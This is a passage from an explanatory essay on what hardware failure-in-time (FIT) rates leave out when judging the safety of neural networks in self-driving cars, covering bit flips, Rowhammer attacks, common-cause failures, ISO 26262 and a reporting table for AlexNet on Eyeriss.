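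Hardware faults cause about 10 wrong frames per billion hours, compared with about 10¹² from the model's own mistakes, but their share of crashes can be much larger than their share of wrong frames. A car that makes 1,080 frame errors an hour can only be on the road if practically all of them are harmless. Suppose the model's mistakes cause one crash in 10 million hours, or 100 per billion hours. Then only about one wrong frame in 10 billion leads to a crash. If half of the ten hardware errors caused a crash, they would add five to the 100. Hardware would then account for about 5% of the crashes, although it caused only about one in 100 billion of the wrong frames. The one-half is deliberately pessimistic, since none of the 46 silent errors in the DriveAV test caused a hazard.

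Hardware faults can also produce errors that no one saw while testing the model. Qutub and colleagues found that a single bit flip could create more than 100 false objects in an image or remove about 90% of the correct detections. A tracker tuned to the network's usual mistakes may handle these errors badly.

Faults can also occur after the network has finished, where many safeguards don't apply. When Jha and colleagues injected errors into Apollo, errors in the steering angle pushed the car outside its normal range of distances in 46% of simulations, while errors in the type of obstacle did so in only 10%. A defective chip affects one car, perhaps only after a year of use, and testing the model on other chips won't reveal it. Engineers can find a model error in one car and fix it in all of them, because it affects every car with the same software.

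### What else the numbers leave out

A FIT rate does not include software bugs. If a program mishandles a particular date, it will do so every time, on every chip. Such a bug is usually called a systematic fault, and the probability that it causes a failure depends on how often the triggering situation occurs.

FIT rates also don't account for deliberate bit flips. An SDC probability describes a fault in a random place, but an attacker can choose the place. If one weight bit in 100,000 ruins the output when it flips, a random flip has an SDC probability of 0.001%, but an attacker who knows the network and can flip that bit will succeed every time. One method is a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Li and colleagues mention Clipper, a later defence against such attacks that builds on their range checks. A low raw fault rate or a clean beam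 test is not evidence that a model is protected against an attacker.

A redundant system fails more often than a calculation based on independent failures predicts if its computers share a cause of failure. In the example of two computers with 1,000 FIT each, the system reached 10 FIT because their failures were independent. If 2% of each computer's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply or an overheated enclosure, both fail together 20 times per billion hours, which raises the total to about 30 FIT. Two chips from the same faulty batch or a bug in the software that compares the computers' results can have a similar effect.

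Finally, a FIT rate does not reflect the severity of errors. A truck misclassified as a bus counts the same as a truck misclassified as a bird. ISO 26262 accounts for severity earlier, when engineers assign an ASIL to a safety goal, so the failures they count afterward should be violations of that goal.

### The case for the FIT budget

Defenders of the FIT budget can reply that it was only meant to limit random hardware failures, and that other parts of the safety process deal with other problems, such as a badly trained network. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) makes the underlying argument that software doesn't wear out, that all its faults are systematic, and that probability methods that work for worn or damaged parts aren't valid for it. The standards therefore control software through requirements on how companies specify, write and test it.

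The reply is a convincing defence of ISO 26262, but it doesn't justify presenting a chip's FIT rate as evidence that a whole driving system is safe. Anyone who gives it also concedes that a separate argument about the model is necessary.

Some researchers want to quantify that separate argument too. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) proposes a target failure probability for components that learn from data. Engineers would start from the target for the overall safety function and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to work out how much the learned component may contribute. The paper argues that systematic faults add to the real failure rate whether or not the standards quantify them.

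This seems more workable for a neural network than for ordinary software, because a network fails on a measurable share of its inputs. But it is hard to collect test data that is representative and large enough. A 1% error rate measured on sunny roads is weak evidence of the error rate in snow, and showing that a dangerous mistake happens less than once in 100 million hours would take more driving than any company can do before launch.

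The line between random and systematic failures isn't always clear in hardware either. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) gives the ISO 26262 definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs unpredictably during the hardware's life and follows a probability distribution. A particle strike fits this definition well, but a manufacturing defect that gives wrong sums only for certain inputs fits less well, because the same inputs may trigger it repeatedly. A soft-error budget won't include such a defect, so the safety argument has to cover it separately.

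### What to state beside a quoted figure

The table below lists the conditions that should accompany a FIT rate. Its example is the 3.2 FIT that Li and colleagues' results give for AlexNet on their version of Eyeriss.

| What to state | AlexNet on Eyeriss |
|---|---|
| Type of number | Failures per billion device-hours |
| What counts as a failure | A change in the top-ranked label; crashes excluded |
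| Hardware included | Four kinds of on-chip memory in one accelerator, about 1.5 MB in total |
| Hardware excluded | Arithmetic latches, control logic, main memory, host processor |
| Type of fault | Soft errors that flip one bit; permanent faults excluded |
| Raw fault rate and its source | 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated to 16 nm from a neutron test at 28 nm |
| Protection | None |
| Network and number format | AlexNet, 16-bit fixed point with 5 integer bits |
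| Method and number of events | 3,000 injections per kind of memory, about 100 SDCs in all |
| Sampling error | About ±0.6 FIT at 95% confidence |
| Use | Continuous operation; each fault affects at most one inference |
| Share of failures that are hazardous | Not measured |

The raw fault rate and the memory size are much less certain than the small sampling error might suggest.

Engineers should report an SDC probability with most of the same entries, and state whether the faults hit only data in use or all the bits on the chip. For a beam test figure, they should add the particle type, the assumed natural flux and the altitude. For a data centre figure, they should add the number of chips, their age, the tests that found the errors, and whether several errors from one bad chip count as one.

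Comparing a FIT rate with the 10 FIT limit also requires a stated safety goal, a list of the other hardware that shares the budget, and evidence for any reduction claimed from error detection or redundancy. None of these exists for AlexNet on Eyeriss, so its rate of 3.2 FIT can help to compare designs but can't show that a car meets ASIL D.
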